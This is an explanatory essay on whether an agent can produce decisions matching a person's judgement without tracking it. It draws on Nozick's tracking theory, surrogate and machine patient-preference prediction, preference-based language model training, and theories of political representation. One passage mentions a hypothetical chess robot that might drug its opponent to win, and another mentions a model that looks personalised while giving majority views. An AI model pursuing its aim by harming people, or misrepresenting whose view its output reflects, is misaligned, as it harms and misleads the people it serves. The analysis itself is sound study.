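# Can an agent's outputs be aligned with a person's judgement without the agent tracking it?

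## What it means to track a person's judgement

When a person (economists say "the principal") delegates a decision, an agent makes it on her behalf. The agent might be a doctor, a relative, a company or an AI system. Economists, medical ethicists and AI researchers study how an agent's decisions come to fit what the person would want. The most obvious way is for the agent to find out what she thinks and act on it. An agent can also arrive at the decisions she would want without responding to her view at all, though it is less clear how far that can go.

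Suppose a patient has a tumour that doctors can treat with surgery or radiotherapy. Surgery removes it in a day, but the recovery is hard. Radiotherapy takes six weeks of short visits and lets her keep working. Her chances of survival are about the same either way. She leaves the booking to an agent, and it books radiotherapy, which is what she would have chosen.

If she had wanted surgery, with the same tumour, hospital and job, one agent would have booked surgery, because it goes by what patients tell the nurse. Another would still have booked radiotherapy, because it books radiotherapy for everyone with that tumour. She can't tell from the booking she got which of the two agents she has.

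### Judgement and interests

The patient's judgement is what she concludes about her case, or would conclude if someone asked her. It can rest on a false belief. For example, she may want radiotherapy because she believes surgery means a month in hospital, when it means four days. Her considered judgement is what she would conclude once informed and after reflection, and she might then prefer surgery. Her interests are what is in fact good for her by the standard in use, such as length of life or freedom from pain, and even her considered judgement can be wrong about them.

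Medical ethics makes a similar distinction for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Under the standard of substituted judgment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes it, a surrogate works out what the patient would have decided if she were able, out of respect for her autonomy. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate asks what would in general be good for her. There are more options for AI systems. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as possible targets of alignment.

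An output is aligned if it fits the person's judgement or her interests, regardless of how it was produced. If a patient is mistaken, it may be impossible to fit both, so "aligned" is unclear unless we specify which one we mean.

### Nozick's condition

The idea of tracking comes from the theory of knowledge. The philosopher Robert Nozick wanted to distinguish knowing something from merely being right about it. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), abridged from his *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he starts with two familiar conditions, that a proposition p is true and that someone believes it, and then adds two more.

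- If p were not true, she would not believe it.
- If p were true, she would believe it.

When both conditions hold, her belief tracks the truth. Nozick means the second to cover nearby situations as well as the actual one, so it isn't redundant even though p is true and she believes it. He borrows a case from Gilbert Harman in which newspapers report that a dictator has died, then all falsely retract the story. One man happens to miss the retractions and goes on believing the truth. Nozick holds that the man doesn't know the dictator is dead, because he would have dropped the belief like everyone else if he had seen the next day's paper.

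Here the patient's judgement takes the place of p, and the agent's output takes the place of the belief. The agent that booked radiotherapy tracks her judgement if it would not have booked radiotherapy had she wanted surgery, and if it would still have booked radiotherapy in nearby situations where she wanted it. The case facts, which are everything about the situation except her own view of it, stay fixed across these situations. They include her scan, her age and her job. What she told the nurse is a trace of her view, since she would have said something else if she had thought differently.

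The agent that books radiotherapy for everyone passes half of this test, because it books radiotherapy whenever the person would favour it. It fails the other half because it would also book it when the person would not. An agent that read the nurse's note only because a colleague's wrong summary had slipped out of the file is like the man who missed the retractions. It relied on the right source, but would have relied on the wrong one if the summary had still been there.

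An agent's output can be caused by a person's judgement without tracking it. Suppose the agent asks her in good faith, she says radiotherapy, and the agent books it because of her answer. If she had said anything else, a hospital rule would have overridden her and the agent would have booked radiotherapy anyway. Nozick makes the same point that a fact can cause a belief while a back-up cause is also present, so the belief might still have been held without the fact.

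Tracking also depends on the surroundings. In an example Nozick borrows from the literature, a driver recognises a barn by looking at it. He knows it is a barn if he is in ordinary country, but not if the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts, even though he looks in exactly the same way. Similarly, an agent that relies on the preference form in the file may track patients' judgement in a hospital where they fill in their own forms, but fail to track it where relatives often fill them in instead.

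In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) apply Nozick's idea to machines, mainly weapons. They require a system to respond both to the facts around it and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. They accept that many such systems are probabilistic, so someone has to decide how reliably a system must respond to count as tracking for a given purpose. They also concede that a system can meet the condition and still pursue bad goals if its controllers have them.

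### Tracking as statistical dependence

Nobody can rerun the patient's afternoon with a different view in her head. What one can do is look at many cases. Write J for the person's judgement, O for the output and X for the case facts. The output depends on the judgement, with the case facts held fixed, if for some facts x and some pair of judgements j and j′

P(O = o | J = j, X = x) ≠ P(O = o | J = j′, X = x).

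Holding X fixed matters here. Suppose patients with small tumours mostly want radiotherapy and patients with large ones mostly want surgery. If an agent books treatment from the scan alone, its bookings will correlate well with patients' wishes across the whole hospital, but not at all among patients with the same scan.

The rate of agreement is a poor test of whether an agent tracks a person's judgement. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with identical case facts, 70 want radiotherapy and 30 want surgery. An agent that books radiotherapy for all of them agrees with 70. Another agent reads each patient's notes hastily and has a 70% chance of booking the treatment she wants, whichever it is. On average, it also agrees with 70. Yet a patient who wants surgery has no chance of getting it from the first agent and a 70% chance from the second.

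The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has rebuilt Nozick's theory on conditional probabilities of this kind, with a threshold of 0.95: the belief must be at least that likely to be present when p is true, and at least that likely to be absent when p is false. By that standard neither agent tracks. Arló-Costa (2006), reviewing Roush's *Tracking Truth*, objects that such probabilities have a different logic from Nozick's conditionals, and that swapping one for the other changes the subject. One of his complaints matters in practice. Standard conditional probability gives no answer when the condition has probability zero. If every patient on record with these case facts wanted radiotherapy, the records are silent on what the agent would have done for one who wanted surgery, and that is exactly what a patient with unusual views needs to know. (Arló-Costa thinks a richer theory of probability could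 repair this particular fault.)

Statistical dependence also doesn't show whether the agent's output matches the person's judgement, or which of them influences the other. An agent that always books the opposite of what the patient wants depends perfectly on her judgement but never matches it, whereas tracking requires the output to change to match. The influence may also run from the agent to the person. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems built to serve human intentions can end up reshaping them. An agent that picks a treatment arbitrarily and then persuades each patient to want it would always agree with its patients. The counterfactual definition of tracking is therefore better, and statistical dependence is evidence of tracking, though sometimes weak evidence.

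### Four combinations

Whether an output is aligned with a person's judgement is separate from whether the agent tracks that judgement, and all four combinations occur. In the table, the standard is the patient's judgement.

| | Output fits her judgement | Output does not fit her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent tracks** | It asks her, she says radiotherapy, and it books radiotherapy. | It asks her, an interpreter garbles the answer for once, and it books surgery. |
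| **Agent does not track** | It books radiotherapy for everyone, and she wanted radiotherapy. | It books radiotherapy for everyone, and she wanted surgery. |

The cases sort differently if the standard is a person's interests rather than her judgement. An agent that follows the patient who is wrong about hospital stays tracks her judgement but may fail her interests. A doctor who books surgery for her without asking may serve her interests without tracking what she thinks at all. In political theory, Philip Pettit draws a related distinction between representatives who respond to the people they stand for and representatives who resemble them.

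### What "does not reliably follow" can mean

The complaint that an agent does not reliably follow a person's judgement covers several different failings, and they have different consequences.

Failing to track a person's judgement may mean that the agent never responds to it. The blanket booker is a pure example. How much patients with the same case facts differ in their judgements limits how often it can expect to agree with them.

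An agent may track patients' judgement only some of the time. Suppose 70 out of 100 patients want radiotherapy and 30 want surgery, and half of each group have notes recording their wishes. The agent follows the notes when there are any and otherwise chooses radiotherapy. All 70 patients who want radiotherapy get it, and 15 of the 30 who want surgery get surgery. The agent agrees with 85 of the 100 patients, but it isn't equally reliable for all of them. It fully tracks the patients with notes and doesn't track the others at all, so a patient who wants surgery gets it only if someone wrote her wishes down.

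An agent may also respond to something that only correlates with the person's judgement. Suppose most self-employed patients want radiotherapy because they cannot stop working, and the agent chooses treatment by employment status. Its bookings will look responsive to what patients want, but it will book radiotherapy for a self-employed patient however strongly she wants surgery. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier with this defect. It distinguished wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Strictly, such an agent does not track the person at all. It uses the case facts better than a blanket rule does, which can be very useful, but it is still subject to the ceiling for agents that ignore the person's view.

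### Trying to do what she wants, and doing it

AI researchers draw a related distinction between what a system is trying to do and what it knows or is able to do. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is now called intent alignment. In his example, the system goes to the shop for apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the system as aligned because it was trying to do whatever H wanted, even though it was wrong about what that was. Learning more about H would make it a better assistant, but it would not make it more aligned.

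In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Evan Hubinger (2020) calls an agent impact aligned if, whatever its motives, it does not take actions that we would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. He defines intent alignment differently from Christiano, using the objective that an agent appears from its behaviour to pursue. The agent is intent aligned if optimal behaviour for that objective would be impact aligned. If it also has what he calls capability robustness, meaning that it still pursues its objective well in unfamiliar conditions, it should be impact aligned. He does not claim the converse, so an agent with the wrong objective may still act acceptably.

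Impact alignment is close to aligned output, but it is a weaker requirement, since the agent only has to avoid doing anything bad, not produce what she would have picked. Its standard is also a collective "we" rather than one person. Intent alignment differs from tracking because an agent can have either without the other. The buyer of apples is trying to please H, but if it never checks its guess, it would have bought apples whatever H preferred. A vending machine follows the customer's choice perfectly but isn't trying to do anything. A capable agent tends to have both, because trying to do what a person wants gives it a reason to find out what that is. Christiano expects such an agent to decide whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. He admits that "trying" is hard to apply to an AI system and that "what H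 wants" is even harder. Tracking is easier to apply because it concerns only how the output would vary with the person's judgement.

Korinek and Balwit make a good case for caring only whether an agent's output is right. They argue that people usually describe AI alignment as a matter of goals, but what ultimately matters to the principal is what the agent does. They add that goals and actions are two descriptions of the same thing, since in a given environment one can work out either from the other. But whether actions reveal a goal depends on the environment. In a hospital where every patient happens to want radiotherapy, an agent that reads the notes and one that ignores them take identical actions, so nobody could work out from the bookings which goal lay behind them.

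### Whether past results carry over

The blanket booker and the hasty reader have the same record so far, 70 agreements in 100, but they can perform differently on new cases. Suppose the hospital takes over a clinic in another town, where only 40 of every 100 patients with these case facts want radiotherapy. The blanket booker drops to 40 agreements in 100, while the hasty reader stays at 70, provided it reads the new patients' notes as accurately as the old ones.

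The blanket booker's results would have been just as good if the new town's patients had resembled the old ones, and a tracking agent can also fail if the new clinic keeps no notes. But the two agents depend on different things staying the same, and the record of agreement does not show which of these things an agent depends on.

The agent may change, as well as the cases it faces. A commenter on Hubinger's post imagines a robot whose only aim is to beat him at chess. While the robot is weak, this aim is harmless, because the robot can only pursue it by playing good moves. A stronger robot with the same aim might work out how to win by drugging his tea.

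An agent can produce outputs that align with a person's judgement without tracking it, because the person is typical, the agent resembles her, their aims overlap, or she picks among the results herself. Any of these can produce aligned outputs in a new case only if it still holds there.

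## How far typical preferences can carry an agent

The agent that books radiotherapy for everyone agrees with most patients without tracking what any of them thinks. A simple formula gives the highest rate of agreement such an agent can reach.

### The ceiling without tracking

Suppose an agent's output O is statistically independent of the person's judgement J once we hold the case facts X fixed. The agent may know every case fact there is, and it may choose partly at random. Among cases with the same facts x, the chance of agreement is the chance that output and judgement are both surgery, plus the chance that they are both radiotherapy, and so on through the options. Independence lets us multiply the two probabilities in each term:

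P(O = J | X = x) = Σⱼ P(O = j | X = x) · P(J = j | X = x).

The agent's probabilities add up to one, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the shares of people who hold each judgement. A weighted average can't exceed the largest share that goes into it:

P(O = J | X = x) ≤ maxⱼ P(J = j | X = x).

Averaging over all the cases the agent meets gives the ceiling without tracking:

P(O = J) ≤ E[ maxⱼ P(J = j | X) ].

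An agent reaches the ceiling by always choosing what most people with the same case facts would choose. It agrees with fewer people if it instead reproduces the spread of opinion. For example, if 70% of patients want a treatment, an agent that treats everyone agrees with 70% of them, while an agent that treats a random 70% agrees with only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Knowing more about the case raises the highest agreement the agent can reach only if it changes which option the majority favours. Suppose the agent learns that 80% of younger patients and 60% of older ones want the treatment, with equal numbers of each. It should still treat everyone, and it still agrees with 70% of patients. If the shares were 95% and 45%, it should treat only the younger patients, and its agreement would rise to 75%.

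Agreement counts every mismatch as equally bad, which is often wrong. Let u(o, j, x) be how good output o is for someone who holds judgement j in case x. The best an agent can do without tracking is

V₀ = E[ maxₒ E[u(o, J, X) | X] ],

and the best it can do when it knows her judgement is

V₁ = E[ maxₒ u(o, J, X) ].

When one mistake is worse than the other, the best choice for an agent that doesn't track each person's judgement can go against the majority. Suppose again that 70% of people want a treatment, but that forcing it on someone who refuses is three times as bad as withholding it from someone who wants it. If withholding it from someone who wants it counts as 1 unit of harm, treating everyone causes an average of 0.9 units per person (0.3 × 3) and treating nobody causes 0.7, so the agent should treat nobody.

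Decision analysts, following Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s, call the difference V₁ − V₀ the value of information. They usually use it to measure how much a decision-maker who doesn't know J would gain by learning it before she chooses. Here we use it to measure how much a person loses when an agent that could have followed her judgement ignores it. The loss is never negative, because an agent that knows her judgement can always disregard it, and it is zero when one output is best whatever her judgement is.

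The mathematician David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible utility function exactly when adding noise to the first could produce the second. If an agent has the case facts and her judgement, adding enough noise to the judgement leaves it with only the case facts. So an agent that uses its information well can't do better without her judgement than with it, whatever the stakes. A hasty or badly translated report of her judgement is less useful than the judgement itself but more useful than the case facts alone.

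### An agent that tracks some of the time

Imagine a hospital with three equally common kinds of case. In the first, 95% of patients would choose treatment, in the second 70%, and in the third 50%. The ceiling is their average, 71.7%. An agent reaches it by treating everyone, because at least half of patients would choose treatment in every kind of case.

Now take an agent that follows the patient's own view in a random 40% of cases and treats her otherwise.

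| Share who want treatment | Majority rule agrees | Partial tracker agrees | Partial tracker agrees with patients who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| All cases | 71.7% | 83% | 40% |

With an agreement rate of 83%, patients who want treatment always get it, but those who want to refuse get their way only 40% of the time, even in the kind of case where half of all patients would refuse.

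We can't even tell from the 83% whether the agent tracks anybody. In another hospital, where the three shares were 95%, 85% and 69%, an agent that treated everyone without looking at their views would also score 83%. We need to know the ceiling to interpret the rate. Agreement reliably above the ceiling shows that the output depends on the judgement, but only if we counted all the case facts. An agent with access to facts that we left out can beat our estimate of the ceiling without tracking. If agreement is at or below the ceiling, we can't tell from the rate whether the agent tracks the judgement, as the blanket booker and the hasty reader showed by agreeing with equally many patients.

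A better test compares patients with the same case facts who want different things. Subtract how often the agent treats those who refuse from how often it treats those who want treatment:

T(x) = P(O = treat | J = treat, X = x) − P(O = treat | J = refuse, X = x).

Majority rule scores 0 and perfect obedience scores 1. The partial tracker scores 0.4, because it treats everyone who wants treatment and 60% of those who don't. The hasty reader also scores 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3), although it errs at the same rate in both groups.

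Even this comparison can mislead if the two groups differ in some way that nobody recorded. The surest method is to change what the person thinks, or at least what the agent sees of it, and keep the rest of the case the same. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) does this with language models by adding different statements from the patient to a clinical case description, such as that she cares more about quality of life than about length of life. One of the thirteen versions states no preferences, and the others cover both ends of six scales, including tolerance of risk, sensitivity to cost and the burden of treatment she will accept. Four models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, give a recommendation, rate how aggressive it is from 1 to 5, and report whether the patient's values influenced it. Recording both the rating and the report is useful because a model could report that her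 values mattered and still give the same advice in every version.

An observer who watches an agent without intervening may be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions, even with a complete record of its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system has learned exactly how well each treatment works in its usual patients. Doctors want to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything anyone has observed. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds in 80% and the second in 40%. An observer can't tell which model the system has, and so can't predict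 which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove when observers can and can't rule out at least one decision in a changed environment. Roughly, ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common in the old data. The theorem covers changes to any variable in the model, and the patient's judgement could be one of them.

### Relatives who choose for a patient

Relatives often have to decide for patients who can't. They are meant to follow the standard of substituted judgment, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the relative's decision ought to match the answer. An unconscious patient can't confirm the answer, so researchers study people who can still speak for themselves. The researchers describe a hypothetical illness, ask each person what treatment she would want,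 and separately ask her relative to predict her reply.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The review pooled 16 studies with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved an intervention needed to save or sustain life. In one, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, depends on a breathing machine and is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than the next of kin whom the law would appoint, and several studies found that doctors did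 worse than either.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That is hard to reconcile with their 68% accuracy if the choice is between accepting and refusing treatment, because random guessing would be right half the time. But chance is a low standard, and it is more useful to compare surrogates with an agent that has never met the patient and knows only what people generally want.

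Shalowitz and colleagues made that comparison using a simple rule based on published research into what Americans want at the end of life. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other research suggested that many people want life-saving treatment if they have even a 1% chance of recovering to a state they find acceptable. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. For scenarios that gave no numbers, the rule went by whether the patient's prospects were described as positive or negative.

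They then applied the rule to the scenarios in the earlier studies that gave enough information. It predicted patients' wishes correctly in 78.5% of cases, and the patients' surrogates did so in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the selected scenarios were easier. Many involved familiar situations such as coma and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). A few years earlier, Smucker, Houts, Ditto and colleagues had found that the most common choice in a group of older patients predicted individual wishes about as well as the surrogates those patients had chosen.

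The rule uses only the patient's medical situation, so the ceiling in these scenarios must have been at least 78.5%. The relatives did not get above it. We would expect their results if they had ignored everything they knew about the patient and gone by common sense about what people want, or if they knew something about her but read her imperfectly, like the hasty reader.

These two explanations differ in which patients get the wrong treatment. In any one scenario, the rule is wrong about every patient who wants the unusual option. If relatives were right about some of those patients, they must have been wrong about a similar number of typical ones to get the same total. Relatives who guessed at random would also be right about some unusual patients, so a fair test has to compare how often relatives predict refusal for patients who refuse with how often they predict it for patients who don't.

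Other findings fit the idea that relatives rely on typical preferences, though they don't prove it. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a second systematic review, which found that surrogates' accuracy was low to moderate and improved in more extreme scenarios. People tend to agree in extreme scenarios, so a guess based on typical preferences would be right more often, but such scenarios may also be easier for a relative who does know the patient. The same article cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of surrogates matched the patient's goals for care at the end of life. Relatives may also substitute their own wishes for the patient's, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not make them more accurate in the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed.

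### Predicting a patient's preferences by machine

If a crude rule predicts patients' preferences as well as relatives do, a better rule might predict them more accurately. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. A computer could look up what similar men want in similar circumstances, rather than what the whole population wants. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, large surveys would record people's preferences in hypothetical medical scenarios, along with their age, gender, education, religion and other characteristics. The surveys would also cover people's general attitudes, values and relevant experiences. A statistical model could then estimate what a particular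 patient would most likely want.

Some of these inputs, such as the patient's age, are case facts. A predictor that relies on them can reach higher accuracy than majority rule over the whole population, but its accuracy is still limited. Other inputs, such as her survey answers about being kept alive on machines, are traces of her view, and a predictor that relies on them tracks her to some extent. Either kind of input can improve accuracy.

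In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to build a first working predictor of whether someone would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the respondents' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy.

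That accuracy is less impressive when compared with majority rule. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, which drew on the same survey, 65.2% of respondents wanted CPR. The samples aren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but an agent that answered yes for everybody would have been right about 65% of the time. The best model added about five percentage points, closing about a sixth of the gap to perfect agreement. The answers it learned from were also poorly informed. Only 9.3% of respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving after CPR outside a hospital, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want CPR.

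Language models might get more out of what a person has said or written. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend what they call a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model further trained on one patient's own material, such as emails, health records or interviews. They had not finished and tested a detailed prototype when they wrote, though they count the Swiss system as an early, related system.

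The closest tests so far have used GPT-4, an old model by 2026, and synthetic patients. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, generated 50 such patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of a patient's choices and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

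The model's improvement as it saw more of a patient's choices may not show that it was tracking that patient. If all the synthetic patients want roughly the same things, the examples mostly teach the model what patients in general want. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, acknowledges that earlier results of around 70% were predictions of average choices from homogeneous data, and sets out to test individual differences. Its 605 simulated patients had preferences that varied as they had in a study of kidney transplants, and each chose six times between two kidneys. GPT-4 predicted a withheld choice with 75.5% accuracy after seeing one other choice by the same patient, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five.

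A single earlier choice can't reveal much about someone, so most of the 75.5% probably comes from typical preferences, or from pairs in which one kidney was plainly better. The gain of 4.5 points from one example to five is better evidence that GPT-4 picked up something about the individual. We can't tell how much without knowing what majority rule would score on the same pairs.

### Objections to predictors, and replies

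Critics of the original predictor object that it uses the wrong kind of information. Even if most people of a patient's age and education would refuse a treatment, that isn't her reason for refusing it, and deciding on that basis doesn't respect her as someone who once made her own choices. The idea of tracking makes this objection more precise. A predictor that uses only demographic data may predict her choice correctly, but it would have made the same prediction if she had wanted the opposite.

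Shalowitz and colleagues propose consulting the predictor only when nobody knows what the patient wanted. It could then inform the relatives' decision or replace it. Patients could also state in an advance directive whether they want a relative or the predictor to decide. Letting patients choose partly answers the objection, because a patient who chose the predictor has the decision made the way she wanted, even though the prediction does not depend on her view of the particular treatment.

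Others argue that respecting someone requires understanding her reasons, which takes a shared history that relatives have and a machine lacks. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows why. They also doubt that relatives often have much insight into the patient's reasons, given how frequently relatives are wrong about what the patient wants. I think the reply succeeds on accuracy, but someone who cares mainly about who decides, or how, has no reason to accept it.

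Starke and Jox raise a more worrying possibility, which Earp and colleagues discuss. Even after training on a patient's own material, a language model might give the view most common in its original training data when the patient held the opposite one. Its answers would then look personalised while reflecting the majority view. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, since developers can control how strongly the new material changes the model, and they want to test it by experiment. Average accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, however, because the patients it harms are a minority, so the experiment would have to report results separately for people with unusual wishes.

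*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma for personalised predictors. If the patient left clear evidence of what she wanted, people can read it and the predictor is unnecessary. If she didn't, her old emails and social media posts won't help. An example from Earp and colleagues partly supports this. A predictor might point to an email from 1990 in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Once somebody has found the email, the family can judge it without a prediction, but they might never have found it among thousands of others. The dilemma also overlooks cases where many remarks each give some evidence of what someone would want, but none is enough alone. It is still unclear whether a model can combine such remarks better than a relative can.

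These predictions are also hard to check. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that preferences can change radically with serious illness, so there is no ground truth once a patient has lost capacity. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports from a systematic review that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways nobody could predict. A predictor that perfectly matched a healthy woman's answers might therefore be wrong about her in intensive care. Earp and colleagues accept this but note that the problem applies equally to relatives' predictions. They suggest comparing all methods on hypothetical scenarios and, where possible, studying people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover.

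How accurate a predictor has to be depends on what it is used for. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, among the critics to whom Earp and colleagues reply, argue that a predictor should clearly outperform relatives before anyone uses it to overrule them or settle disputes between them. For a patient with no relatives, a predictor that only matched the accuracy of relatives would be an improvement. Even the crude 2007 rule would meet that lower standard, at least in the kinds of scenario on which it was tested.

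### Pooled feedback from many people

AI developers rely on typical preferences on a much larger scale. To train a language model, they commonly show people pairs of responses and record which one each person prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use these choices to fit a reward function that scores responses, and then train the model to produce high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the choices directly, without a separate scoring step. Both methods treat the choices as if everyone had the same preferences.

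Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study alignment when users' preferences differ. They divide users into types, each with its own reward function, and look for the single policy with the highest average reward across types. They prove that anonymous choices don't provide enough information to determine even how the responses rank by average reward. This holds with as few as two responses and two types of user, for any continuous model of how people choose, and collecting more data doesn't help.

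Suppose, for example, that 60% of recorded choices favour a cautious answer over a blunt one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, someone who values the cautious answer more by an amount d picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The data might come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers caution, with d = 0.41, or from one in which 65% of people prefer caution by 2.44 and the other 35% prefer bluntness by 5. Both populations would choose the cautious answer 60% of the time. But the average reward is higher for the cautious answer in the first population, by 0.41, and for the blunt answer in the second, by about 0.16, because the minority there has much stronger preferences.

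Knowing which answers came from the same person helps. If everyone in the example chose twice, independently, 36% of people in the first population would pick the cautious answer both times, and about 55% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use such paired answers to estimate how much preferences vary and to approximately correct DPO for that variation. A developer can recover the best policy with an answer from every type of user on every pair, but Shirali and colleagues prove that, for more than three types, any direct method in a broad class has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores makes use of those pairs, but requires building and storing more models.

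Ordinary DPO instead ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. This amounts to majority rule when there are two responses, but with more, the ranking can depend on which alternatives the developers happened to include. Shirali and colleagues checked this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards they estimated from the answers. Changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the ranking in 306 of the questions, and it changed the top choice in 136.

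The result can also be a compromise that few people want. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, even though long and short ones both have a higher average reward.

Fixing the training method would not make the model respond to the individual reader. The best single policy in this example produces long and short summaries equally often for everyone, including the reader who can't stand long ones. Shirali and colleagues accept this limitation when the system can't tell which type of user it is serving, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than personal taste.

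## Agents that resemble the person

A rule that treats everyone alike fails a person with unusual wishes. An agent that shares those wishes might serve her well, even if it never asks her anything.

### Sending someone who thinks alike

Suppose a person has a seat on a committee but can't attend. She could send a deputy who will vote as she instructs and ring her if something unexpected comes up. Or she could send a friend who thinks much as she does, and leave the vote to the friend's judgement. Philip Pettit (2010), in *Representation, Responsive and Indicative*, uses a committee case of this kind to distinguish two sorts of representative. He calls the deputy responsive and the friend indicative, because the friend's views are a sign of what the person's own views would be.

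If we know what the person thinks, we can predict how a responsive deputy will vote. With an indicative deputy, we reason the other way, from the deputy's vote to what the person would probably think. This works even for motions the person has never heard of, which is an advantage over instructions.

However, the friend does not track the person's judgement. If the person had come to the opposite view of a motion, and the committee had seen the same papers, the friend would still have voted the same way.

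Pettit argues that choosing an indicative deputy gives the person a kind of control. The votes suit her because she chose the deputy for that reason, and she would have chosen someone else if her outlook had been different. The argument works only for the outlook she had when she chose. A cyclist might send another cyclist to a transport committee. If she had been a motorist, she would have sent a motorist, and the votes would have changed to match. But if she is still a cyclist and comes to oppose one cycle lane because it would cut through a park, her deputy will vote for it anyway. She controls the general direction of the votes but not any single vote, unless she can recall the deputy in time.

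The power to recall a deputy also matters for people's freedom. Pettit's wider theory of freedom holds that people under a master are unfree even if he is kind, and a deputy nobody could remove would be in a position somewhat like a master's.

Pettit also counts citizens' assemblies as indicative, such as the one British Columbia drew largely by lot in 2004 to review its electoral system. The argument from choice is weaker there, because an individual citizen hasn't picked any of the members. A lottery can make an assembly resemble the public as a whole, but the assembly may have no member who thinks as she does.

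### Representatives who set their own course

Political scientists usually explain good representation by sanctions. A representative serves her voters because they can remove her if she ignores them. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, calls this induced representation, since the threat leads the representative to do what she otherwise would not. She contrasts it with gyroscopic representation, in which the representative follows a direction of her own and voters elect her because they like that direction. In the pure case, which Mansbridge says never occurs, voters have no power over the representative, only over the legislature, because they decide who sits in it.

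Gyroscopic representation is one use of what Mansbridge calls the selection model. The model applies when the agent already wants, for reasons of her own, to act much as the person would want, and the person has good information about those reasons or about the past conduct that reveals them. Choosing the agent carefully is then more efficient than watching her afterwards. Mansbridge thinks these conditions hold in a small but significant set of cases.

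As part of her argument, Mansbridge infers from an experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci that tight control can spoil the work of officials who already wanted to do it well. Deci paid some people to solve puzzles and did not pay others. In a later session, with the experimenter out of the room, those who had been paid solved fewer puzzles than those who had not. Solving puzzles is very different from holding political office, so the inference is a stretch. It also gives no reason to loosen control over an official who never had the right motives.

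She would still keep some control over representatives. Voters need to be able to keep a good representative and remove a bad one fairly easily, so she objects to both term limits and privileges that protect sitting members. She also wants some monitoring, which can be occasional. She borrows Matthew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz's comparison between police patrols, which look for trouble continuously, and fire alarms, which citizens set off when they find it.

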